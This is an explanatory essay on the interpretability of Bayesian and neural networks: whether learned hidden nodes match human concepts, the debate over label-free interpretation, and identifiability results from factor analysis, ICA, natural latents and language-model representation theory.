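# Whether the learned nodes of Bayesian networks and neural networks match human concepts

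## The argument that a node's label does not give it meaning

A Bayesian network is a graph that shows how a set of variables depend on one another, together with a rule that gives the probabilities of each variable. The variables are the graph's nodes, and the arrows between them never form a loop. A standard example, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has five nodes. The season affects whether it rains and whether a lawn sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler can each wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every setting of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. People can read this graph in a few seconds.

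A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, which gives the unit's own number, called its activation. In a feedforward network, these numbers pass only from earlier layers to later ones. Training adjusts the weights to make the network's outputs more accurate. What the network has learned is stored in thousands or billions of these weights, so people can't read it the way they read the sprinkler graph.

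Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of AI, wrote in "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" that people may find it nearly impossible to work out why, or even how, an algorithm based on a complicated neural network reached a judgement. They thought programmers could inspect decision trees and Bayesian networks far more easily, so an auditor might find the reasons there. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, quoted the passage in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), where he tried to state the common view among engineers. In a footnote, he raised one of his own doubts about that view, that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no intuitive human concept may be no more transparent than a large neural network.

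He closed with three open questions. He asked whether a system of 200 logical rules, which might be easier to read than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, would still be easier to read if each had 100,000. With the network, he noted, one can at least query the probability of some proposition X. He also asked whether the categories predict transparency at all, since a logic-based system and a Bayesian network can express the same probabilistic model. Finally, he asked how much of a system's transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the interface people use to inspect it.

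In *Bayesian vs Neural Networks* (2021), Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on systems that generate text, made the practical case for Bayesian models in medical decision support. He argued that a developer can tell doctors and regulators what such a model does and what evidence supports each part, whether data, clinical trials or expert judgement. The developer can also update one part without changing the rest, for example when new figures arrive on how well the Pfizer vaccine protects young Asian men against the Delta variant of Covid. Reiter did not think this made Bayesian networks better in general, and wrote that using one to find cats in pictures would be "stupid". He also called them transparent but not intuitive, since most people struggle with probabilistic reasoning even when they can see every step.

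Everything on Reiter's list depends on somebody knowing what the nodes stand for. A developer who cannot tell which node means "vaccinated" and which means "needs intensive care" does not know where in the network to enter the trial result. This dependence is the target of the counterargument.

### Where the counterargument comes from

The argument goes back to a 1976 essay, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", by the AI researcher Drew McDermott. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the essay's central passage. McDermott complained that his colleagues gave their programs and data structures names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show, and he is more likely to fool himself than anyone else. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034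 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding.

McDermott's complaint covered semantic networks as well as loops. These networks are graphs of labelled nodes that AI programmers used to store knowledge. Ireson-Paine's 2009 appreciation of the essay reports that McDermott spent three pages on the abuse of "is a" links in them. She explains that a wishful name records what the programmer would like the program to do, regardless of what it actually does.

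The point came up again when Muehlhauser announced his post on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Transparency in safety-critical systems*. One reader objected to the remark that one can at least query a Bayesian network about X. The reader said this assumes that some node corresponds exactly to what we mean by X, that we know which node it is, and that we know how we know. Another reader replied that Bayesian networks can handle many queries that match no single node, such as the probability of A given B. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because whoever poses the query must still express A and B as settings of nodes and know what those settings mean.

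John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives the fullest statement of this argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His target is the sprinkler network, and his argument has four steps.

1. The mathematics of a Bayesian network makes no use of the labels. For the sprinkler network, the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product of table entries, P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet), and the words in this formula serve only to tell the variables apart.
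2. Anyone can therefore replace every label with a random string, and the model keeps the same content.
3. To interpret a model is to connect its internal variables to things in the world. If researchers find a unit in a neural network that responds reliably to trees, and only to trees, they have interpreted that unit.
4. For a Bayesian network, the same job is to take a node, disregard its label, and work out what it stands for. This is the job that people already face with neural networks, and they are no better at it in the one case than in the other.

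A small calculation illustrates the first two steps. Suppose (the figures are invented) that on a spring day the chance of rain is 0.5 and the chance that the sprinkler runs is 0.1, independently, and that the pavement is wet exactly when at least one of them happens. The chance of a wet pavement is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, and the chance that it rained, given a wet pavement, is 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91. Renaming the nodes X7, Q2 and B9 does not change the answer. Wentworth pointed out that the same graph could describe his sleep, with room temperature and exercise in place of rain and sprinkler, and his productivity the next day in place of slipperiness. On that reading, 0.91 might be the chance that the bedroom was too hot, given a bad night, and nothing in the arithmetic would show which reading was meant.

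Wentworth thought it might be lucky that neural networks were pulling ahead in capability, because their unlabelled nodes make it obvious how little we know about them. When a node is labelled "sprinkler", people can easily assume they know what it means.

The four steps differ greatly in strength. Nobody in the discussion that followed seriously disputed that the calculations ignore labels. The third step is a definition, which several people rejected. The fourth is a factual claim about what researchers can do, and Wentworth offered no measurements to support it.

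Part of his conclusion also follows without any appeal to labels. A feedforward neural network is itself a directed graph without cycles. It meets the definition of a Bayesian network if each unit is treated as a variable that, given its inputs, takes the value the unit computes with probability 1. One commenter made roughly this observation in passing. So for any opaque feedforward network, there is a Bayesian network with the same nodes that is just as opaque. This settles Muehlhauser's question about categories, because it shows that being a Bayesian network does not guarantee transparency. People who call Bayesian networks transparent have smaller, more interpretable ones in mind, and the disagreement is over how interpretable those networks would remain if they had to do what neural networks do.

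### Following a calculation and grounding its nodes

Much of the disagreement under Wentworth's post came from two meanings of "interpretable", which a commenter called "white-boxing" and "grounding". White-boxing means being able to follow a calculation, seeing which internal quantities feed into which and tracing an output back to the inputs that produced it. Grounding means establishing what in the world each node corresponds to. The commenter suggested that Bayesian networks and decision trees have a clear advantage in white-boxing and a much smaller one, if any, in grounding.

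The separation explains why some participants talked past each other. A researcher in program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) pointed to work that approximates complicated learned models with decision trees, and asked whether anyone would deny that the tree is easier to interpret. The researcher counted it as a victory that one can trace any decision back through the branches. Another participant agreed that one can do this but doubted that it would help much for a tree large enough to imitate a language model like GPT-3. A person could check one decision and still have little idea what the tree would do in a new situation.

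Another exchange was about a hand-written program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. An engineer called such a program interpretable because anyone who reads it can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth said it was not interpretable, at least not as a tree detector, because it tracks greenness. Both were right about the program. The engineer wanted to know in advance where it would fail, and he could work that out by following the calculation. But he also had to know that the input was colour and that trees lose their leaves, so his prediction relied on some grounding at the level of the pixels.

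Most people who defend Bayesian networks do so because a person can trace each inference. Wentworth's argument is compatible with this, but it implies that a perfectly traceable explanation may have the form "node 129368 is high because node 19387645 is high". A person can check such an explanation line by line without learning anything about the world.

### Networks whose nodes people have already grounded

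The sprinkler network looks readable partly because its labels describe what the data record. A node called "season" usually takes its value from a calendar, and "sprinkler" may take its value from a sensor on the valve. One commenter concluded that step two of the argument is false as stated, because variables have labels when the data have labels, and removing them turns a model of a known process into a model of an unknown one.

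This is a good objection, and it limits Wentworth's argument to hidden variables. An observed variable gets its meaning from the way it was measured. If a column of data comes from a rain gauge, the corresponding node stands for what the gauge records, whatever the node is called. A hidden variable never appears in the data, so no measurement gives it meaning. The model infers its values, and someone chooses a label for it afterwards. But the objection helps neural networks as much as Bayesian networks, because their inputs and outputs are also tied to data, such as pixels or the categories that people assigned to the training pictures. In both kinds of network, the problem is with the nodes between the observed ones.

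People who build a network by hand also ground its hidden nodes. A doctor who adds a node for "infection" decides what it means and fills in the tables to match. Several commenters thought it unfair to compare such a network with a trained neural network. Wentworth replied by extending his argument to large programs written by humans, which he said are uninterpretable for the same reason, though he admitted this sounded like trolling. In his view, variables in real code drift away from what their names suggest, and many common bugs can be seen as cases of this drift.

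A contributor to the thread under *Transparency in safety-critical systems* had described the mechanism nine years earlier. Someone writes a piece of code to compute X and names it for that purpose. Later it also computes Y and Z, and for those it fails once in ten thousand runs. Security reviewers infer the code's purpose from its name and leave out tests they would otherwise have written. The contributor's proposed remedy was close to McDermott's G0034. Two teams build the system separately and test each other's version without seeing the source. Each team then reviews its own program with the names scrambled, believing it is the other team's. But the contributor admitted that code loses half its transparency without its names and comments. Reviewers trust labels because they are usually informative, so they can be misled when a label is inaccurate.

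Variable names in hand-built models can drift from what the variables hold, but these models still differ from learned ones. When a programmer finds that a variable no longer holds what its name implies, there is a record of what it was meant to hold, and someone can correct either the code or the name. A node produced by training never had an intended meaning. Wentworth conceded that, for systems of equal size, the problem is much more severe when a machine generates the system. But he argued that the comparison was unfair, because people praise networks they built by hand, and nobody can build by hand a network that does what neural networks do. To match them, a Bayesian network would have to learn its structure and hidden nodes from data, and would then lose the grounding its builders had supplied.

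The defence works for tasks like recognising pictures. It is weaker for Reiter's hospital, where a hand-built network of moderate size may be what is needed. Neural networks can also be grounded by design, since some designers train them with chosen nodes that stand for named concepts from the start.

### Smaller models

Even without labels, a model with fewer parts is easier to understand, and a probabilistic model may need fewer parts than a neural network for the same task. This point comes from a comment, apparently by Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, who agreed with most of Wentworth's post but thought its title too strong. Suppose a neural network needs N unlabelled parameters for some problem and a probabilistic program needs M, which may be much smaller. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously more interpretable and the title is wrong. If M is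 a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the program may still be easier to understand in some sense, but nobody will understand either model.

It is uncertain how far apart M and N would be in practice. One commenter replied that flexible probabilistic models need about as many parameters as neural networks do. The commenter thought that far fewer would be enough only when the modeller already understands the process, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything that can be learned from them. If so, small Bayesian networks are readable largely because people use them where a small model is enough.

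### The stored model and the inference procedure

A Bayesian network separates what the system has learned, which is stored in the graph and its tables, from the procedure that uses them to answer queries, which programmers wrote and understand. A neural network mixes the two. A critic of Wentworth's accepted that large collections of Bayesian nodes are hard to read but argued that this separation still matters a great deal. If researchers discovered that a neural network's internal computation carried out a known algorithm for Bayesian inference over some enormous Bayesian network, they would rightly celebrate, even if they could not read the enormous network. Anyone who starts with a Bayesian network already knows how the system does its inference. The critic added that more structure leaves less room for dangerous computations and less to inspect.

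Wentworth called this a decent argument and said he at least partly accepted it. But he maintained that a neural network has basically the same structure as a Bayesian network considered without its inference procedure. Both are circuits in which each node depends directly on only a few others or on one layer of others.

When a Bayesian network with exact inference returns a bad answer, an engineer knows that the fault lies in the graph, the tables or the evidence, because the inference procedure is proven correct. An engineer can't narrow down the source of a neural network's errors in this way. This advantage of Bayesian networks shrinks as they grow, because exact inference is generally too slow for large networks and engineers turn to approximations, which add their own errors. Even with exact inference, being able to follow the calculation doesn't reveal what a hidden node stands for.

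Another commenter suggested that models which generate their observations are easier to interpret, because one can intervene on a node (set it to a chosen value) and see which part of a generated picture changes. Wentworth answered that people can intervene on neural networks too, and that in any large system, including a probabilistic causal model, a single node is probably the wrong thing to adjust. The commenter agreed about single nodes but thought that a generative model would make the failure easier to see, because the picture would change in only a small patch or look wrong.

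### Restricting what a model can learn

The most constructive reply came from a researcher in probabilistic programming who posts as xuan. Probabilistic programs generalise Bayesian networks to models written as code that makes random choices. xuan accepted that systems which learn such models tend to produce uninformative variable names, and proposed treating "naming interpretability" separately from "structural interpretability". A modeller can achieve structural interpretability by restricting the learning algorithm's search to models whose form people understand.

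xuan gave two examples. Brenden Lake and colleagues built a system in 2015 that learns programs for drawing handwritten characters. In 2019 Feras Saad and colleagues described one that explains a series of measurements over time by combining a few standard components, and a user can read off from the learned program whether the series is likely to be periodic, to follow a linear trend or to change abruptly at some point. Here the learned parts are meaningful because the designers allowed only meaningful parts. For the names, xuan expected language models to help, since people had begun to use them to restore sensible names to code that someone had deliberately scrambled.

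This answers Wentworth's fourth step for these systems. If the only ingredients are "periodic" and "linear trend", nobody has to rediscover what a learned component means. Automatic naming is a weaker answer, because a plausible but untested name for a node is what McDermott warned about.

Byrnes accepted that the method works for handwritten characters, but he worried about much larger models. He pictured a system that models the whole world, including the colour of tyres, the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day and when to try a particular inequality in a mathematical proof. Such a model would be perhaps a billion times more complicated, and he did not expect its structure to remain readable. He also could not see how anyone would attach English labels to the hunches of a great physicist at work. xuan replied that people already build and use large models, such as the Unity game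 engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator called GLEAMviz. No single person understands all of any of these, but they are still far more transparent than a neural network. However, human engineers built all three, and xuan acknowledged in the same comment that the automatic construction of such models was in its infancy in 2022.

### Which version of the claim survives

The claim in Wentworth's title is not true as written. For many tasks, people have a Bayesian network with a few dozen nodes that they chose and measured themselves, and it is more interpretable than a neural network in every sense proposed in the debate. Even when the nodes are learned, knowing the inference procedure helps somewhat with interpretation, as Wentworth acknowledged. A modeller can also sometimes keep learned nodes meaningful by limiting what the algorithm can learn.

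Byrnes proposed a replacement title saying, in effect, that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". That version is defensible because one can rewrite a feedforward neural network as a Bayesian network. Muehlhauser had already said nearly the same thing in a footnote.

When an algorithm infers a hidden variable from data, the variable's place in a Bayesian network does not guarantee that it matches a human concept. The argument from labels makes this likely but does not prove it. Replacing the labels with random names shows that the calculations ignore them, but it leaves open whether a patient investigator could work out the meanings from the pattern of connections and the grounded nodes at the edges. For example, an unlabelled node that rises every spring and falls every autumn would be fairly easy to interpret. There are theorems about how far the data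 determine a hidden variable and when one model's hidden variables can be translated into another's.

### Whether inscrutability was inevitable

Three years later, Byrnes (2025) made a broader argument in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, after being puzzled by a 2022 tweet of Yudkowsky's about the security of AI systems. Byrnes asked whether the programmers of a generally intelligent machine would write facts such as "tires are usually black" into its source code. If they did, the code would become too long to understand, because the world is complicated. There are many types of tyre, some are not black, and black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. Byrnes cited Cyc, a decades-long project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, as a warning. If they did not, they would instead write a learning algorithm that finds out about tyres for itself. That algorithm may be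 short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and what GPT-3 learned was still inscrutable.

Some respondents thought the dilemma was sound. One, who had started out programming alongside veterans of 1980s expert systems, argued that rule-based methods had lost to large arrays of numbers in the 1990s and would never recover, because perception requires weighing many pieces of uncertain evidence at once. Another cited a proof by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, that a computable predictor can handle complex sequences only if it is itself complex.

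Legg's result sets a minimum size for a capable system, but it doesn't show whether people would recognise the parts. Even a very large system could be made of parts that are each easy to understand. Size is an obstacle in itself, though. A commenter in the 2022 discussion imagined a network of a billion nodes, each with a few accurate paragraphs of description, and thought it would still overwhelm anyone who had to decide whether to trust it. But that person could look up any node that mattered, which would be impossible if the nodes had no descriptions.

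The commenters who resisted Byrnes's dilemma mostly looked for a middle course, in which people control the form of the facts but do not write the facts themselves. One suggested that people might have hoped for a learning algorithm that stores its concepts in data structures of a known format, even if there are a billion of them. Another compared the problem to writing secure software, where engineers restrict the methods of construction from the outset, because proving an arbitrary program safe afterwards can be hopeless even when the program is tiny. The example was the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one, and which was still unproven in 2025. Controlling the form in this way is xuan's restriction of the model space on a larger scale, and it has the same gap. With a known format, an engineer can tell that a given structure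 is a concept and how the system uses it, but not which concept it is.

Another proposal was to accept that gap and divide the system into a part that predicts the world and a part that holds its goals. The predictive part could be inscrutable, since a very capable machine will know things that people do not. Only the goals would need to be legible, and they could be simple. If training left them illegible, one might replace them with readable ones. This plan still requires some grounding, though far less than a complete reading of the system would. Whoever replaces the goals has to know which nodes they are, and a goal that refers to people or harm has to connect with whatever the predictive part uses to represent people and harm.

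## What mathematics says about whether data fix a hidden variable

Anyone who tries to replace a trained system's goals assumes that some variable in the system definitely stands for them, and anyone who tries to ground a learned node assumes something similar. Statisticians had problems with this assumption long before neural networks, in factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden variables called factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the theory that developed from these problems.

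The central concept is identifiability. A model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. A coin with an unknown chance of heads is identifiable, because enough tosses reveal that chance. Suppose instead that a computer draws a hidden number from a normal distribution and prints "heads" whenever the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio of the distribution's mean to its standard deviation. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 10, so we can't distinguish these two settings however many results the computer prints.

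### Rotating two factors

In that example only the parameters are uncertain, but in factor analysis the meaning of the hidden variables is uncertain too. In an invented example, pupils differ in verbal skill V and numerical skill N, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A pupil's reading score is V, the arithmetic score is N, and the score on word problems is V + N, each with a little measurement error. This is a small Bayesian network with two hidden nodes and three observed ones.

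Rotating the factors by 45 degrees replaces V and N with two new variables, G = (V + N)/√2 and D = (N − V)/√2. These are also independent and normal with variance 1. The weights that connect factors to tests, called loadings, change to match.

| Test | V | N | G | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Word problems | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

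The covariance of two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. For reading and word problems, this is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1 with the old factors and 0.71 × 1.41 − 0.71 × 0 = 1 with the new ones. For reading and arithmetic, it is 0 with the old factors and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with the new ones. The covariance of arithmetic and word problems is 1 with either set, and the variances (1, 1 and 2, before measurement error) are also the same.

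Means and covariances determine a normal distribution, so the two networks assign the same probability to every set of scores. But the nodes in the first network stand for two separate skills, while those in the second stand for general ability, G, and a leaning towards numbers or words, D. In the first network, a pupil with V = 1 and N = −1 is good with words and bad with numbers. In the second, the same pupil has average ability and a strong leaning towards words. If an analyst fitted the second network and labelled its first node "verbal skill", the label would be wrong and the test scores could not reveal the mistake.

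Any other angle works as well as 45 degrees, so there are infinitely many such networks. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that many popular neural networks for generating data also assume normally distributed hidden variables, so they have the same problem. The problem also appears in current research. *DSReg* (2026) restates a theorem by Klindt and colleagues about world models that learn by predicting their own internal representation of the next moment. If the world's hidden variables are normally distributed, this training recovers them only up to a rotation, so each learned variable may be a mixture of several real ones. Under somewhat different assumptions, *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) proves recovery up to a linear transformation plus a shift, which allows even more mixing.

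### When the mixing is not linear

The linear problem has a solution if the hidden variables are not normally distributed. Suppose V and N were spread evenly between −1 and 1. The pupils would fill a square when plotted on these two axes, with G and D running along its diagonals. G and D would no longer be independent, because a pupil with an extreme value of G would sit in a corner of the square, where D is close to 0. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of difference between the hidden variables and their mixtures. Mixtures of independent variables tend to look more normal than the variables themselves, so ICA searches for the directions in which the data look least normal. It recovers the hidden variables up to their order, sign and scale.

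Real data rarely arise by linear mixing. The pixels of a photograph, for instance, depend nonlinearly on the position of an object. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing can be any function. The argument builds on a construction that Darmois published in 1952.

Requiring hidden variables to be independent rules out very little, as an example with height and weight shows. We can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of exactly the same height. This percentile is independent of height, because at every height it runs evenly from 0 to 100. Height and the percentile together determine weight, so they are two independent variables that account for the data perfectly. But we could equally start from the ratio of weight to height squared and take each person's height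 percentile among people with the same ratio. That pair is also independent and also accounts for the data perfectly. Almost any smooth combination of height and weight can serve as the starting point.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the result to neural networks. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each learned variable follows one factor of variation, such as the position, size or colour of an object in a picture. The paper proves that for any model with independent hidden variables, there is another that produces the same data but whose hidden variables each change whenever any one of the original variables changes. An algorithm trained only on the pictures cannot determine which model produced them, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to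 one model is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with infinite data.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that favours the right answer, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images with 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to pick them out without labels for the true factors. The experiment covered only one family of methods and mostly simple pictures.

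### Extra information that settles the matter

Several kinds of extra information can rule out the false solutions. In the school test example, suppose pupils in a second country take the same tests, and verbal skill varies more there, with a variance of 4 instead of 1. V and N are still independent, but G and D now have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. If the hidden variables must be independent in both countries, only V and N meet the requirement.

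Here the country is an auxiliary variable, an observed quantity that changes how the hidden variables are distributed. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that each of its values adds independence requirements. With enough of these requirements, the hidden variables become identifiable even when the mixing is nonlinear. They can also become identifiable from data collected over time, if each hidden variable depends on its own past but not on the past of the others, or from a second view of the same events, such as a sound recording to go with a video.

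A preference for sparsity, meaning few connections, also favours V and N. They need four arrows to the tests, whereas G and D need five and every other rotation needs six. This preference is a mathematical version of xuan's proposal to restrict what a model can learn. It finds the right variables only if the world is sparse in the assumed way. If a general ability affects all three tests, preferring fewer arrows leads to the wrong network.

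Interventions provide more direct evidence. Suppose a tutoring programme raises reading and word-problem scores by one point each and leaves arithmetic unchanged. In the first network, only V changes, while in the second, G rises by 0.71 and D falls by 0.71. Anyone who assumes that the programme acts on a single hidden variable will choose the first network. But suppose a good night's sleep raises reading and arithmetic by 0.71 and word problems by 1.41. This changes only G in the second network but both V and N in the first, so someone making the same assumption about sleep would choose the second network.

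Whether data fix a hidden variable therefore depends on which changes an investigator can make or observe. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this central to its account of interpretability. One of its examples is a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. The method can recover both sentiment and topic if they sometimes change separately, but if they always change together, it recovers something that is neither.

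| Extra information | What the data still leave open | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing of independent variables that are not normal | Order, sign and scale | Hyvärinen and colleagues |
| Time series in which each variable depends on its own past | Order, and any stretching or reversal of each variable's scale | Hyvärinen and colleagues |
| Known groups or periods with different distributions | Order, and a function of each variable taken by itself | Hyvärinen and colleagues |
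| Paired samples in which concepts vary separately | Order and scale | Joshi and colleagues |

It is harmless if the data don't fix the order or scale of the hidden variables, since a person can interpret a temperature node in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It can matter more if the data fix only a function of each variable, such as its square in the simplest models with known groups. The square of an object's position to the left or right of the centre gives its distance from the centre but not which side it is on.

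### When another model must contain the same variable

All of these results assume that there are true hidden variables to recover. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) dropped that assumption in *Natural Latents* and asked when someone can be sure that a variable in their own model has a counterpart in someone else's. Their question bears directly on Wentworth's earlier argument about labels, because translating between two models doesn't require either model to have labels.

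Their theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. They assign the same probabilities to two observables, X1 and X2, which could be measurements at two places. Each explains the connection between X1 and X2 with a hidden variable, which may be quite different in the two models. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out hers. The theorem involves two conditions.

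- **Mediation:** once the hidden variable is known, X1 and X2 are independent. The hidden variable accounts for everything that they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** the hidden variable can be worked out from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone.

The setup requires both agents' variables to satisfy mediation, and Alice's to satisfy redundancy as well. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

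To see why this is sufficient, suppose Bob's variable did not determine Alice's. By redundancy, Alice's value can be worked out from either X1 or X2. So even with Bob's variable known, learning X1 would reveal Alice's value and thereby give information about X2. But by mediation, X1 gives no further information about X2 once Bob's variable is known. This is a contradiction, so Bob's variable must determine Alice's.

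No weaker condition would give Alice her guarantee, because Bob could use X1 itself as his hidden variable. That choice trivially satisfies mediation, since X1 and X2 are independent given X1. The guarantee then holds only if Alice's variable is a function of X1. Bob could also choose X2, so her variable must be a function of X2 as well. Together these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

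This half of the proof relies on an unusual case, in which Bob's hidden variable is a copy of one of the two measurements. Wentworth and Lorell say that, "absent further constraints", only natural latents have the guarantee. If Alice knew that Bob's hidden variables were compact summaries, or that he had learned them as people do, a weaker condition might be enough.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Either of two chunks of the gas, some distance apart, is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, so redundancy nearly holds. Given the temperature, the detailed motions of the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in the other, so mediation nearly holds too. Any model that fully explains the connection between the chunks must therefore contain a variable, or a combination of variables, that determines the temperature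 to a close approximation.

A second example quantifies the approximation. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median result, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median nearly satisfies redundancy, because the two batches usually have the same median. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the median of the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. The approximate form of the theorem implies that any variable that mediates between the batches, including the bias, determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

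Natural latents often don't exist. An exact one requires a quantity that a person could compute from either X1 or X2 alone, with the same answer every time. The school tests have no such quantity. Reading and word-problem scores correlate at about 0.7 because both draw on verbal skill, which mediates between them. But nobody can work out a pupil's verbal skill from the word-problem score, which also depends on numerical skill. So Alice has no guarantee that Bob's model contains verbal skill, and the rotated factors show that it doesn't have to.

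In a long examination with 1,000 vocabulary questions, either half would give nearly the same estimate of a pupil's vocabulary, and the halves would be nearly independent given that estimate. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with 1,000 rolls of a biased die, divided into two batches of 500. Different modellers can expect to share the variables that affect many separate observations. The season in the sprinkler network would qualify if the data included months of temperatures and day lengths, but not if they covered only a single morning's rain.

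The theorem has other limits when Bob is a person and Alice is a machine. They must make the same predictions about X1 and X2, but a machine may be most useful where it predicts better than people do. The person's concepts must also fully explain the connection between the observables. The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to find out which words refer to which variables. They also expect many learning systems to converge on natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, but they offer this as an intuition and don't prove it.

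### What next-token prediction determines

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The final step of this prediction is simple enough to prove exact theorems about. The network turns the text so far, x, into a list of numbers f(x), its representation. It has another list g(y) for each possible next token y. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

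The predictions depend only on the scores, so one can apply any invertible linear transformation to f and cancel it in g without changing the predictions. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves this. It also proves that even a perfect predictor's representation can contain directions along which a quantity could vary without affecting the next prediction.

So the rotation problem returns in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the predictions can't fix the meaning of any single coordinate of the final representation. But if two models give exactly the same probabilities, their representations usually differ by at most a linear transformation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates and proves the theorem that implies this. The theorem requires a diversity condition,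 that the lists f(x) and g(y) between them use every dimension. The condition is easy to meet, since GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, removed the diversity condition and allowed the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. They studied regularities such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". They proved that, under suitable conditions, certain regularities of this kind hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. If researchers find such a regularity in one model, it therefore follows from the model's predictions and isn't an accident of one training run. This gives interpreters of neural networks a better starting point than Darmois's construction would suggest, because linear transformations keep straight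 lines straight.

These theorems require exactly equal predictions, which no two trained models make. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee similar representations when the difference in predictions is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure. In their construction, one model's representations form clusters, each pointing towards the output list of its most likely answer. A second model has the same clusters and output lists in a shuffled arrangement, so that clusters which were neighbours are now far apart. Scaling up the numbers in the output lists makes both models almost certain of the same answers, so the difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero while the two arrangements stay as different as before.

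Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in practice when they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some of the networks performed about equally well but had quite dissimilar representations. The effect may be weaker in language models, because the construction relies on near-certain answers and text often has many plausible continuations. They also defined a stricter measure of distance for which close predictions do imply similar representations. In tests on artificial data, wider networks were closer together by this measure.

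A model could learn the same wrong representation in every training run. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, therefore distinguish two properties. Statistical identifiability means that every run yields the same representation, up to some simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the representation also matches the factors that generated the data.

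Researchers have proved that the inner layers of many networks are statistically identifiable up to a rotation and an error, which is small if the later layers roughly preserve distances. They admit that this condition is difficult to test. Independent component analysis (ICA) can then remove much of the rotation. When they compared two training runs of a small language model, Pythia-160M, ICA achieved only about a quarter of the improvement possible with the best rotation. Whether retrained networks learn the same features is largely a question for experiments.

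Structural identifiability requires further assumptions, including that the factors are independent and not normally distributed, and that the generating process roughly preserves distances. On artificial images with known factors, an ordinary autoencoder (a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it) followed by ICA separated the factors at least as well as purpose-built methods. The rotation problem can therefore be solved in practice when the assumptions are close to true.

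### Representations as mixtures of concepts

The most ambitious result for language models comes from Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*. They assume that text arises from hidden concept variables such as tense, topic and sentiment. They then show that, under certain conditions, the representation is approximately

f(x) ≈ A · log p(concepts | x) + b

Here log p(concepts | x) is a list of log-posteriors, the logarithms of the probabilities of every value of every concept given the text so far. If a text begins "Yesterday the committee", the past tense might be 98% likely and the present tense 2% likely, so the list would include their natural logarithms, −0.02 and −3.9. The matrix A mixes all the numbers in the list by weighted sums, and b is a constant. If the theorem applies, the concepts are present in the representation, but an investigator has to undo the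 mixing to find them.

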